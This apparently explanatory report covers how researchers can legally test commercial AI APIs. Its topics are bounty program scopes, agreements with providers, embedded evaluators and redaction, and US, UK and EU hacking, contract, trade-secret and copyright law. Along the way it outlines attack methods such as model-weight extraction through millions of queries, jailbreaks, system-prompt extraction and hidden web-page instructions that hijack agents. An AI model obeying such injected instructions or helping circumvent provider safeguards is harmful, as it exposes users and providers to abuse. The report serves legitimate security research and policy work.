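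Anthropic's policies allow nearly the same testing, though they have no equivalent sentence authorizing it. The 2025 policy explicitly covers privilege escalation, in which a user gains access that her account should not have. Both policies bar attacks on other people's accounts and any exploitation beyond the minimum needed to prove a flaw. A researcher who reads her own file from her own second account meets both conditions.

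Google's cloud rules would probably cover the test if the API belongs to a cloud product that handles sensitive user data. Microsoft's Copilot bounty pays up to $20,000 for improper access control, but it covers only the consumer assistant, not APIs that Microsoft sells to businesses. Microsoft says that a report outside the scope of one bounty may still earn an award under its standard policy.

OpenAI has put most of its bounty money into this sort of work. It first raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*). *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a further increase that November. A critical flaw in a core product, including the API, can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. Exceptional cases can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses for a good report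 and past contributions. The $172,000 maximum is about 23 times that of the Safety Bug Bounty.

OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers only to flaws in software that it distributes, not to problems on its own servers. A researcher who reports a server flaw could therefore be paid and credited without the flaw being listed in the public CVE catalog that security teams search, and the public may never hear about it.

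### Stealing part of a model

Now suppose she wants to repeat the 2024 extraction on a current model, first measuring its width and then recovering its last layer.

Among OpenAI's programs, the Safety Bug Bounty comes closest to covering model extraction, because it accepts vulnerabilities that expose proprietary information. A model's secret width or a matrix of its secret parameters would seem to qualify. But OpenAI's 2024 conduct rules forbid researchers to access or use its confidential data and require them to stop testing as soon as a flaw exposes any. If those rules still apply, a researcher could look for the leak but would have to stop once she had learned the width. Extracting the matrix after that would break the rules, even if each additional query was an ordinary API request.

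In the same 2024 rules, OpenAI invites academics to send papers on "the disclosure of model weights" to a special address, and says it may reward them in very limited cases. This is encouraging, but the invitation concerns completed research and does not specify how much of a model a researcher may extract to do it.

OpenAI says on a help page that its disclosure policy explains how to request authorization for testing, but the June 2026 text of the policy does not. It refers researchers to the bounty page for the rules and offers an encrypted channel for reporting incidents. A researcher who wants authorization would have to write to the general disclosure address and hope that the right person reads the message.

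Anthropic's rules are less favorable. Even if the 2026 wording leaves model stealing in scope, Anthropic forbids tools that "generate substantial amounts of traffic" and tells researchers not to keep any data they collect. The 2024 method takes millions of queries, and the researcher has to store the answers long enough to compare them. Neither of Anthropic's texts makes an exception for this kind of test.

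Microsoft has the clearest definition of model theft, which it describes as the ability to infer or extract a model's architecture or weights. It rates this Critical when those are confidential. The definition covers attacks that use only the model's ordinary answers, provided the results are accurate enough. A model's width is part of its architecture, so even the cheaper half of the 2024 attack, which recovers only the width, could qualify. But Microsoft tells researchers in its Copilot bounty to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. For those models, Microsoft's definition may help a researcher judge how serious her finding is without giving her permission to look for it.

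Google also pays for reports of model theft, up to $5,000 according to Particle News. This shows that the company wants such reports, but not how many parameters a researcher may extract or whether she may publish them.

The size of the rewards also gives a researcher reason to stop after finding a model's width. For one GPT-3.5 model, extracting the last layer would have cost Carlini's team about $8,000 in API fees, compared with $800 for the width. OpenAI's safety bounty normally pays at most $7,500, and Microsoft's bounty table lists $8,000 for the most serious leaks of this type. A researcher who extracted the whole layer would probably do no better than break even, while one who reported only the width could make a profit.

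### Studying jailbreaks

A jailbreak study needs a different sort of permission. The researcher might want to send each company's model a thousand prohibited requests, each reworded in several ways, and count how often the model complies. She would use her own accounts and not touch anyone else's data, so the companies could object only to the content of the requests and answers.

OpenAI's 2024 rules contain the most favorable clause for the researcher. They keep jailbreaks "strictly out of scope" for rewards but extend the company's legal safe harbor to research on model issues that otherwise follows the policy. She would report the results through a separate form for feedback on model behavior. The clause would protect her from legal action by OpenAI, but it does not mention the automated systems that may suspend an account for sending prohibited requests.

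Anthropic asks for jailbreak reports by email, with enough detail for its staff to reproduce them. A customer who finds a jailbreak by accident can safely assume that Anthropic wants to hear about it. But the request for reports does not give researchers permission to search for jailbreaks by sending thousands of prohibited requests, especially while the 2025 policy excludes adversarial testing.

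Google similarly encourages people to report jailbreaks through its products. Microsoft accepts reports of harmful content through its researcher portal under the label "AI derived harm." It publishes a list of the categories that interest it, which includes answers that provide information on chemical or biological weapons that is not readily available to the public. It does not rate the severity of these reports, and its portal cannot accept material that depicts child sexual abuse. These details help a researcher decide what to report after a study, but they don't set limits for the study.

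The companies sometimes explicitly allow people to look for jailbreaks and pay them for what they find, but only people accepted into a separate program. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests. In July 2026, OpenAI raised its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards to $50,000.

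## How is a test agreed with a provider in advance?

If no public policy clearly permits a test, such as extracting the last layer of a current model, the researcher has to get the provider's permission for that specific test.

The simplest route is for the researcher to write to the provider's security or disclosure address, describe the test and ask for written permission, as Carlini did with the people he knew at OpenAI. Anybody can ask, but the provider doesn't have to answer. She can also apply to a researcher-access program, through which a provider gives free or cheaper use of its API to projects it likes. The lower price doesn't change the rules on what she may send, so she would still need written permission for anything the terms forbid.

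An invitation-only bounty gives her that permission in a standard form. She applies, signs the provider's terms and attacks a target the provider has chosen.

The remaining two routes are mostly for organizations. A provider may sign a contract with an outside evaluator, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, or agree to let a government institute test its models. OpenAI has used both routes. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it reported giving outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved before training was finished) and the final launch candidates. It named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes as its partners. An individual researcher would normally have to join one of these bodies to get the same access.

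### What the agreement has to settle

Suppose OpenAI agreed to let her measure the width of a current model, which for GPT-3.5 took up to 40 million queries. Before she sent the first one, the two sides would need to settle:

- Who may run the test, and from which accounts. The provider's abuse team can then recognize the traffic.
- The exact model and version. Providers update models, and a measurement that begins on one version and ends on another may be worthless.
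- The permitted methods. Because measuring the width also exposes part of the last layer, the agreement should limit how many tokens she measures and what she may compute from the answers.
- The number of queries and their rate. Forty million queries in ten days is about 46 per second, while the same number spread over 30 days is about 15.
- When she must stop, for example if the service slows down or another customer's data appears.
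- A contact on each side who can halt the test, and someone at the provider who can unblock her account.
- Whether the provider will confirm her result. She should get this promise early, because once the provider has her findings, it has less reason to help her prove them.
- Who reads the draft, how long they have, and whether they may only comment or may also remove facts, delay publication or forbid it.

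Real agreements differ most on the last point. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies. METR needed a company's approval to publish non-public details, and the terms included a right to withdraw. But METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy, and they had no right to approve or reject it.

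The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring and negotiating these agreements. An academic would usually depend on her university's lawyers, who may never have seen such a contract.

### Anthropic's invitation-only bounties

In a bounty, the provider writes the terms, and a researcher can only accept or decline them. In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack an unreleased safety system. It offered early access in a controlled environment and up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 for a second round, which targeted an unreleased version of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system meant to stop its models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The round ended on May 18, 2025, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants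 into a new program.

The current program mainly covers safeguards already in use, with occasional rounds on classifiers that Anthropic hopes to launch. An accepted researcher gets a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced model. She then tries to get detailed answers to the questions.

In return, she signs a nondisclosure agreement. She may tell people that the program exists and that she takes part in it. She needs Anthropic's permission to disclose the questions, the other participants' names, details of the safeguards, information about the models, or any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed. The public terms give no end date for this obligation. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share and publish whatever she submits.

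Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a working universal jailbreak would help people who want to build biological weapons, and the list of questions might too. The rule on fixed jailbreaks is harder to justify, although a variant of a fixed jailbreak might still work, or the original might work on another company's model.

Participants give up the right to publish any later findings when they join, so the terms also remove the threat of publication that normally makes a vendor hurry. If Anthropic left a participant's jailbreak unfixed for a year, the participant could not warn the public without breaking the agreement. Before joining, anyone who needs a publication, such as a doctoral student, should ask for permission to publish.

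### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Outside evaluators can generally publish more than bounty participants, even though they see more secrets. OpenAI has let independent groups test early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, their work covered risks including deception, hacking and planning laboratory experiments.

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access like an employee's. The six evaluators use company equipment and internal tools and have a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators can see this material and tell the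 public what they conclude. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI made similar agreements a month later. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it named four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior; Transluce, a research lab with its own disclosure policy; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A right to request a delay is weaker than a right to impose one, but an assessor that hopes to keep its access may find a request hard to refuse.

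| Arrangement | What the provider can redact | Power to delay or block publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety bounty | Almost everything | Anthropic must consent, with no time limit |
| METR's pilot with four companies | Non-public details | No approval of the final report |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Sensitive information, through narrow redactions | No veto |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay |

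How much a report loses through redaction depends on its subject. After OpenAI reviewed one METR evaluation, METR left out details of a checklist and some long extracts from a model's reasoning. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the cuts did not affect the report's conclusions or tone. METR also reported that companies in the spring 2026 pilot had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except in cases it noted in the text.

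The cuts were much heavier in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which was a broad power because the report was written largely from internal records. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

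METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly where the gaps are but can't check what was removed. The gaps matter because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

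A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company would not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

### When a government steps in

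A government institute doesn't need a provider's money, which removes one threat to its independence, but its access can depend on other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests advanced models, usually before their release. It relies on companies to share them, and the most important of those companies are American.

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the institute would not get the new models until American authorities had tested them. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had requested the delay. A senior U.S. official told Politico the reason was that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. *White House Asks OpenAI,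 Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) gave a more specific reason, which was that the White House wanted to make sure U.S. systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had lifted the restriction and that developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, noted that the administration and the two companies had not immediately responded to requests for comment. White's letter of December 4 also describes Anthropic's work with the institute as continuing. The reports do not establish whether the institute ever tested the three September models, or what it was able to do with them.

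METR, a private American organization, was not excluded in the same way. It published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic, on the day of the model's release.

### Is the access worth the conditions?

The best argument for accepting a provider's conditions is that some facts are available only inside the company. An outsider with a customer account may miss a dangerous ability because a filter hides it, or may overestimate a danger because she can't see a safeguard. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the company's August report and other internal data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. No customer could have made that judgment from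 a model's answers, and the agreement let METR publish it.

Providers also have reason to be careful about whom they give access to. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own that year. In March, thieves stole a key to its account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. They happened even though METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels and tells only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model, which they discuss by code name (METR, 2026). A group with looser practices, such as a university team that shares a laptop, would be a bigger risk.

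One reason to want testers to be independent is that the provider can end the arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR is not, because it has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR had already acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to give up the audit. A month later, Anthropic published its promise not to veto METR's reports, which answers part of this criticism. But the promise is worth less if Anthropic can decline to host the next study.

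Money creates a similar problem because, as Tech Policy Press warned, many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepts free access and tokens. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, does take payment. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

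METR's record suggests that evaluators depend heavily on developers. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of models, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three, done without any company's involvement, all covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. Every listed evaluation of an OpenAI or Anthropic model was a partnership, although METR occasionally tests models after release without the developer's help.

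In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued for a way to keep the access while reducing the need for trust. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wanted evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only a verdict. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could form their own views and judge the evaluators. That scrutiny would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra expected some redactions to protect companies' intellectual property. METR's November report came out six weeks later with most of its best evidence missing, so readers had to trust METR's judgment on that subject.

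A common standard would leave less to negotiate each time. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from a coalition called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in third-party evaluations. A small evaluator can cite it when a provider offers less. But it does not settle how evaluators embedded in a company should work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said there were still no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

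A security researcher can often get what she needs from a provider without giving it lasting control over what she publishes. METR has to read internal documents to judge whether a company keeps its safety promises, so the company will want some control over what METR repeats. A researcher measuring a model's width needs only permission, an account that stays open and someone to confirm the answer, so she has little reason to accept a lasting ban on publication in return. She could instead offer to withhold a short list of specific numbers, as Carlini's team did, and ask for a fixed review period and the right to tell readers that something is missing.

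## Which laws can an attack on an AI API break?

Written permission from the provider removes most of the legal risk of a test. Without it, the same queries may breach a contract or violate hacking, trade secret or copyright laws, most of which long predate commercial language models. In the United States, breach of contract is usually the easiest claim for a provider to prove, while the hacking statute carries the heaviest penalties and is the most open to dispute.

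### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal hacking law. Congress passed it in 1984 and has expanded it several times. Its central provision makes it illegal to obtain information by deliberately getting into a computer without permission, or by going beyond the permission one has, which the law calls exceeding authorized access. Courts apply it to almost any computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and injured companies can sue.

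Good intentions are not a defense. Albert, Penney and Kumar explain in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* that courts ask whether the defendant meant to get access, not whether she meant harm. The three had earlier written a paper with Bruce Schneier on the legal risks of attacking machine-learning systems. Kumar has warned that testing the security of "any operational system" might violate the CFAA (Berkman Klein Center, 2020).

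At that time, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a person exceeds authorized access just by breaking a website's terms. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police officer, had used his valid login to a police database to look up information for a man who offered him money. The Court overturned his conviction. Under its "gates-up-or-down inquiry," a person either may enter a part of the computer or may not. She exceeds her authorized access when she obtains information from files, folders, databases or other areas that are off limits to her. If she is allowed into the database, using it for a bad purpose doesn't violate this provision.

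But the Court said in a footnote that it was not deciding whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can. AI providers can therefore still argue that a contract is enough, and they use contracts to forbid many things that their APIs technically allow.

Some cases are still easy to decide. A researcher who uses a stolen API key has no authorization. One who opens a stranger's stored conversations has obtained files that are off limits to her, which is very close to the Court's example. A provider's disclosure policy may authorize her to look for flaws that expose such files, but only within the policy's limits.

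Opening a new account after a ban is legally risky. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a company acted without authorization when it kept using Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. The decision predates *Van Buren* but largely fits that case's test of whether the gate to a system is open or closed, since revoking someone's access closes it. A researcher who receives such a letter should stop testing and talk to a lawyer.

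### Is a jailbreak through a paid account unauthorized access?

A customer who jailbreaks a model has a valid key and sends an ordinary request. Legal scholars often call this "direct prompt injection" to distinguish it from instructions hidden in a web page or email.

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, makes the best case that bypassing a provider's content restrictions violates the CFAA. Under *Van Buren*, liability depends on whether a technological gate keeps the user out. Kilovaty argues that content restrictions are such a gate, because they are code that separates permitted output from forbidden output, and that someone who knowingly gets around them has gone through it while it was closed. He compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form to view or change restricted records. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of the CFAA, considers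 SQL injection illegal even though the attacker only types text into a box that the site provides.

Kilovaty also answers two objections. The first is that the user has not obtained any stored information, because the model writes its answer on the spot. Kilovaty replies that it should not matter legally whether the information already existed. The second objection is that customers often get forbidden content by accident. Kilovaty replies that the prompt's wording can be evidence of intent, since nobody accidentally adds a long string of symbols designed to defeat a refusal.

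The best argument against finding a violation is that the user never enters another area. Albert and colleagues note that parts of *Van Buren* treat access as almost physical. On that reading, a jailbreaker is like someone who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into telling him a secret, which may be wrong but isn't breaking in. Other passages in the decision refer only to obtaining information from "off limits" areas, which would help a provider. Albert and colleagues conclude that a court could reasonably find a violation but that the law does not clearly require it to.

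For an ordinary jailbreak, the second argument is stronger. The examples in *Van Buren* are places where information is stored, and a model's tendency to refuse certain requests doesn't divide it into places. Kilovaty concedes that a barrier may have to be a "real barrier" rather than a "speed bump," and that this distinction, which he takes from Kerr, is hard to apply to AI. He suggests that courts may need a new approach based on the user's intent and how dangerous the content is. But the CFAA doesn't distinguish dangerous information from harmless information, so that approach would be closer to writing a new law than to interpreting the current one.

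The provider has a stronger case if the jailbreak reveals something the provider stored and deliberately withheld. Many providers put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before each user's request. A court could more easily treat that text, or private records the model memorized in training, as an off-limits file.

Carlini's team didn't have to get past a refusal or a filter to carry out its model-stealing attack. If another customer had run the same attack without OpenAI's permission, the company would have struggled to identify a technical barrier that the customer had bypassed. It would probably have had to argue that its contract restricted access, and the Supreme Court left open whether a contractual restriction is enough.

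The statute is also hard to apply to hidden instructions. If someone plants them on a web page and another person's AI agent follows them, the person who accesses the computer is the agent's unsuspecting user, who did not intend to. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, published in Cornell Policy Review, describes such attacks in its subtitle as falling "through the cracks of cybercrime law." A researcher can avoid involving an unwitting victim by testing only her own agent on her own page.

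### When a test causes damage or loss

The CFAA also forbids knowingly sending a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damaging a computer, even if the researcher is allowed to use the account. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Courts have generally held that a leak of confidential information isn't damage by itself, so Albert and colleagues think a prompt that only extracts information is unlikely to break this rule.

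The number of queries matters more here than their content. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a union organized so many calls and emails to a homebuilder that they disrupted its systems. A federal appeals court found that this disruption could count as damage, even though each message was harmless on its own. The court rejected the builder's separate claim of unauthorized access because the public was free to call and email the company.

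A researcher who sends tens of millions of queries, as Carlini's team did, could face a similar claim, but only if she slowed the service for other customers and the provider could show that she meant to. Keeping to the provider's rate limits is good evidence that she did not intend to disrupt anything.

A company suing over financial loss usually has to show that it lost at least $5,000. That threshold is low, because loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offense and assessing the damage. Two engineers who each spend 40 hours on an investigation at $75 an hour would cost $6,000. But *Van Buren* also suggested that the loss must come from technological harm, such as corrupted files, so the cost of rewriting a filter after a jailbreak might not count.

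Companies have tried to use the same provision to stop people from talking about a flaw. In 2008, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a conference talk on weaknesses in the Boston subway's fare cards. The transit authority sued and got a temporary order blocking the talk, arguing in part that presenting the findings would be a forbidden transmission of "information." The judge who later heard the case doubted this because the statute uses the word beside technical terms such as "code" and "command." The judge let the order lapse, but the conference was already over.

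### What federal prosecutors have promised

In May 2022, the U.S. Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who try to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. A researcher looking for a leak between customers' accounts could fit this description well.

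The policy might not cover a researcher who studies racial bias or harmful advice, because she is not looking for a security flaw in the usual sense. HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research."

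The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it at any time. State prosecutors can still bring charges under state hacking laws, and a provider can still sue.

California's version of the CFAA is especially relevant because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in the state. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a federal appeals court held that someone who is generally allowed to take data doesn't violate the California law by using a method the terms forbid. The ruling helps a customer who collects API answers with a prohibited script.

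### Contracts and trade secrets

In 2024, OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from reverse engineering its models and from bypassing its rate limits or protective measures. A provider can prove a breach of such terms with its own logs, without having to show that the customer accessed a system that was off limits to them.

Contract law is the most settled source of liability, and it can apply even when the federal hacking law, the CFAA, does not. The data company hiQ persuaded an appeals court that copying public LinkedIn profiles was probably not unauthorized access under the CFAA. But in November 2022, a trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ soon agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it.

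An academic would normally owe less in damages. Contract damages generally compensate for a loss, and a customer who pays for her queries and deletes the results may cause hardly any. But the provider can close her account immediately and ask a court to order her to stop. Publishing a working attack could increase the damages, depending on what the terms allow the provider to claim.

Trade secret law is a more serious threat to a researcher who extracts parameters. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a commercial model almost certainly qualify, and its width may too. The researcher is liable only if she acquires, uses or discloses the secret wrongfully. The law's definition of "improper means" includes theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain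 secrecy, but explicitly excludes reverse engineering.

Someone who calculates a matrix from a model's ordinary answers can argue that this is reverse engineering, but she probably promised not to reverse engineer the model. Courts have not settled whether breaking that promise makes the method improper. That promise is also different from a promise to keep a secret that the provider has shared.

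*Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) is the most useful precedent for providers. A competitor's contractor used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a website where anyone could get a quote for free. The appeals court held that taking enough quotes could amount to taking the secret database behind them, even though the quotes were public. A provider could argue that collecting millions of API answers could likewise amount to taking the matrix that produced them. The comparison isn't exact, because the bot copied the database's contents, while Carlini's method infers numbers that the API never returns. No court appears to have ruled on that kind of extraction.

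### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress had measures such as DVD encryption in mind, but the law also covers software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

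For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported the request and wanted it to cover other harmful outputs as well. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Office about the value of such research. In its recommendation, the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) agreed that the research was valuable but opposed an exemption, mainly because it thought section 1201 probably did not forbid the research in the first place. It considered three kinds of barrier:

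- A login is a classic access control. But most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the user had no right to use them. The Office applied this to researchers who open new accounts after a ban.
- A rate limit doesn't require the user to supply a password or anything else to get in. It only requires her to slow down, and a researcher who adds delays between her requests is complying with it.
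- Filters and trained refusals do not work like a lock, because an almost infinite variety of prompts will get past them. A jailbreak goes through the same processing as any other prompt, so it does not disable or bypass the safeguard in the sense the law requires.

The Office also thought an exemption would not solve the researchers' real problem, because providers would still own the servers and could enforce their terms by closing accounts. It saw a risk that granting one would imply that similar research without an exemption was illegal.

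The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office on these requests, disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. It thought using a prompt to extract a hidden system prompt would be circumvention, because the provider had trained the model not to reveal it, so it supported an exemption. The Office replied that the techniques described to it were unlikely to count as circumvention.

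The Librarian adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Suzy Wilson, a senior lawyer at the Office, stressed in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the decision was about the scope of the law, not a judgment on the research. On the Hacking Policy Council's side, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning "good news" because researchers could now cite the government's view that common techniques do not violate section 1201.

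That view should carry some weight with a judge, but it isn't binding, and the Office repeatedly called the evidence thin. Researchers also can't rely on the existing exemption for security research. It requires a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's permission, and a researcher who attacks a hosted model without permission has neither.

The U.S. Copyright Office accepted petitions for the next round of exemptions until August 24, 2026, and on October 28 it sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) does not list all ten, so it is unclear whether they include another request for AI research. The Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which will need a full review. The security research exemption should therefore continue until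 2030. Supporters of new exemptions have until December 7, 2026, to submit evidence.

If the AI researchers try again, they will need better evidence that section 1201 has stopped a project, and they will have to address the Register's "significant reservations" about authorizing research on other people's servers. She worried that the cost of running large models for unauthorized tests might make providers less willing to offer free or cheap access.

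### New AI laws leave researchers where they were

American states have begun to regulate the most advanced AI models, but these laws do not protect people who test the models. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten bills in seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), including measures that have become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills mostly require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Disclose.io found no safe harbor in any of the bills for authorized, good-faith security research that uses an advanced model, and no new offense for researchers.

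The review mainly concerned people who use AI to test other systems, such as a penetration tester who asks a model to help interpret a scan of a client's network. Michigan's bill would require developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a model, and the definition does not mention whether the target's owner agreed. Disclose.io infers that developers will respond by refusing more requests that look like hacking, though the bills themselves concern disasters with at least dozens of casualties or, in many cases, over $1 billion in damage. Any stricter filters or quicker account suspensions would also affect people testing the provider.

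Connecticut has the best-worded definition of a cyberattack: access that is unauthorized or exceeds the authorization granted. Under this definition, a test with the owner's permission is not a cyberattack, but a provider can still treat it as misuse of its model.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may be stricter than American law for a researcher with a valid account. Section 1 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. Access is unauthorized without consent to access "of the kind in question." In 1999 the House of Lords applied those words strictly to an American Express employee who was allowed to open some customers' accounts but opened others. A British prosecutor could therefore argue that a provider consents to ordinary prompts but not to attempts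 to extract its secrets, and that the researcher knew this from the terms of service. The Act applies to a researcher who is in Britain even if the server is in California.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act has no defense for good-faith security research. British security companies have spent years campaigning for one, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a statutory defense for researchers who meet certain safeguards. Researchers can rely on that defense only if Parliament has since enacted it.

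European Union law leaves most of this to member states. A 2013 directive requires them to criminalize intentional access to an information system "without right," at least when the case is not minor and the intruder infringes a security measure. As with the American gates, it is unclear whether a content filter counts. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, known as NIS2, encourages but does not require governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers and to exempt researchers from civil liability. The Cyber Resilience Act imposes new duties on manufacturers but doesn't give researchers permission to look for vulnerabilities. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), those duties include a 24-hour deadline, in force since September 11, 2026, for an early warning about a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting.

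Some member states have gone further:

- Belgium introduced legal protection in 2023 for people who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission. They must act without intent to harm, do no more than necessary, and report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity center. They need the center's consent to publish.
- Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to exempt good-faith research under similar conditions. The researcher may not seek any financial gain beyond her normal pay, must report the flaw immediately, and may not disrupt the service. She must delete any data she obtained within ten days of the repair.
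- Germany's justice ministry published a draft exemption in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed within days and parliament did not pass it.

The Belgian and Portuguese rules suit a search for a server bug better than a jailbreak study or an extraction that takes millions of queries. Since most of the leading providers are American, a researcher may still face legal action in an American court, which neither law binds.

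### Has a provider ever taken a researcher to court?

There appears to be no public case of an AI provider suing a good-faith researcher for testing its model, or of a prosecutor charging one. An example of a section 1201 threat would have helped the supporters of the 2024 exemption, but the Copyright Office noted that they had not produced one. However, a warning letter could stop a project without becoming public, and companies have threatened security researchers in other fields for decades.

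When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court in February 2024 to dismiss parts of the case and said the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms. OpenAI wasn't suing anyone over the prompts, but Albert and colleagues cite the accusation as a sign of how a provider might describe a researcher's work in a dispute.

In February 2025, OpenEvidence, a smaller AI company that runs a medical question-answering service, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in federal court in Massachusetts. It accused Pathway of gaining access with false credentials and using prompts to extract the service's system prompt. The complaint combined claims under the CFAA, trade secret law, section 1201 and the terms of use. An academic who used her own account and reported her results to the provider would be in a much better legal position,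 but a company's lawyers could start with the same claims against her.

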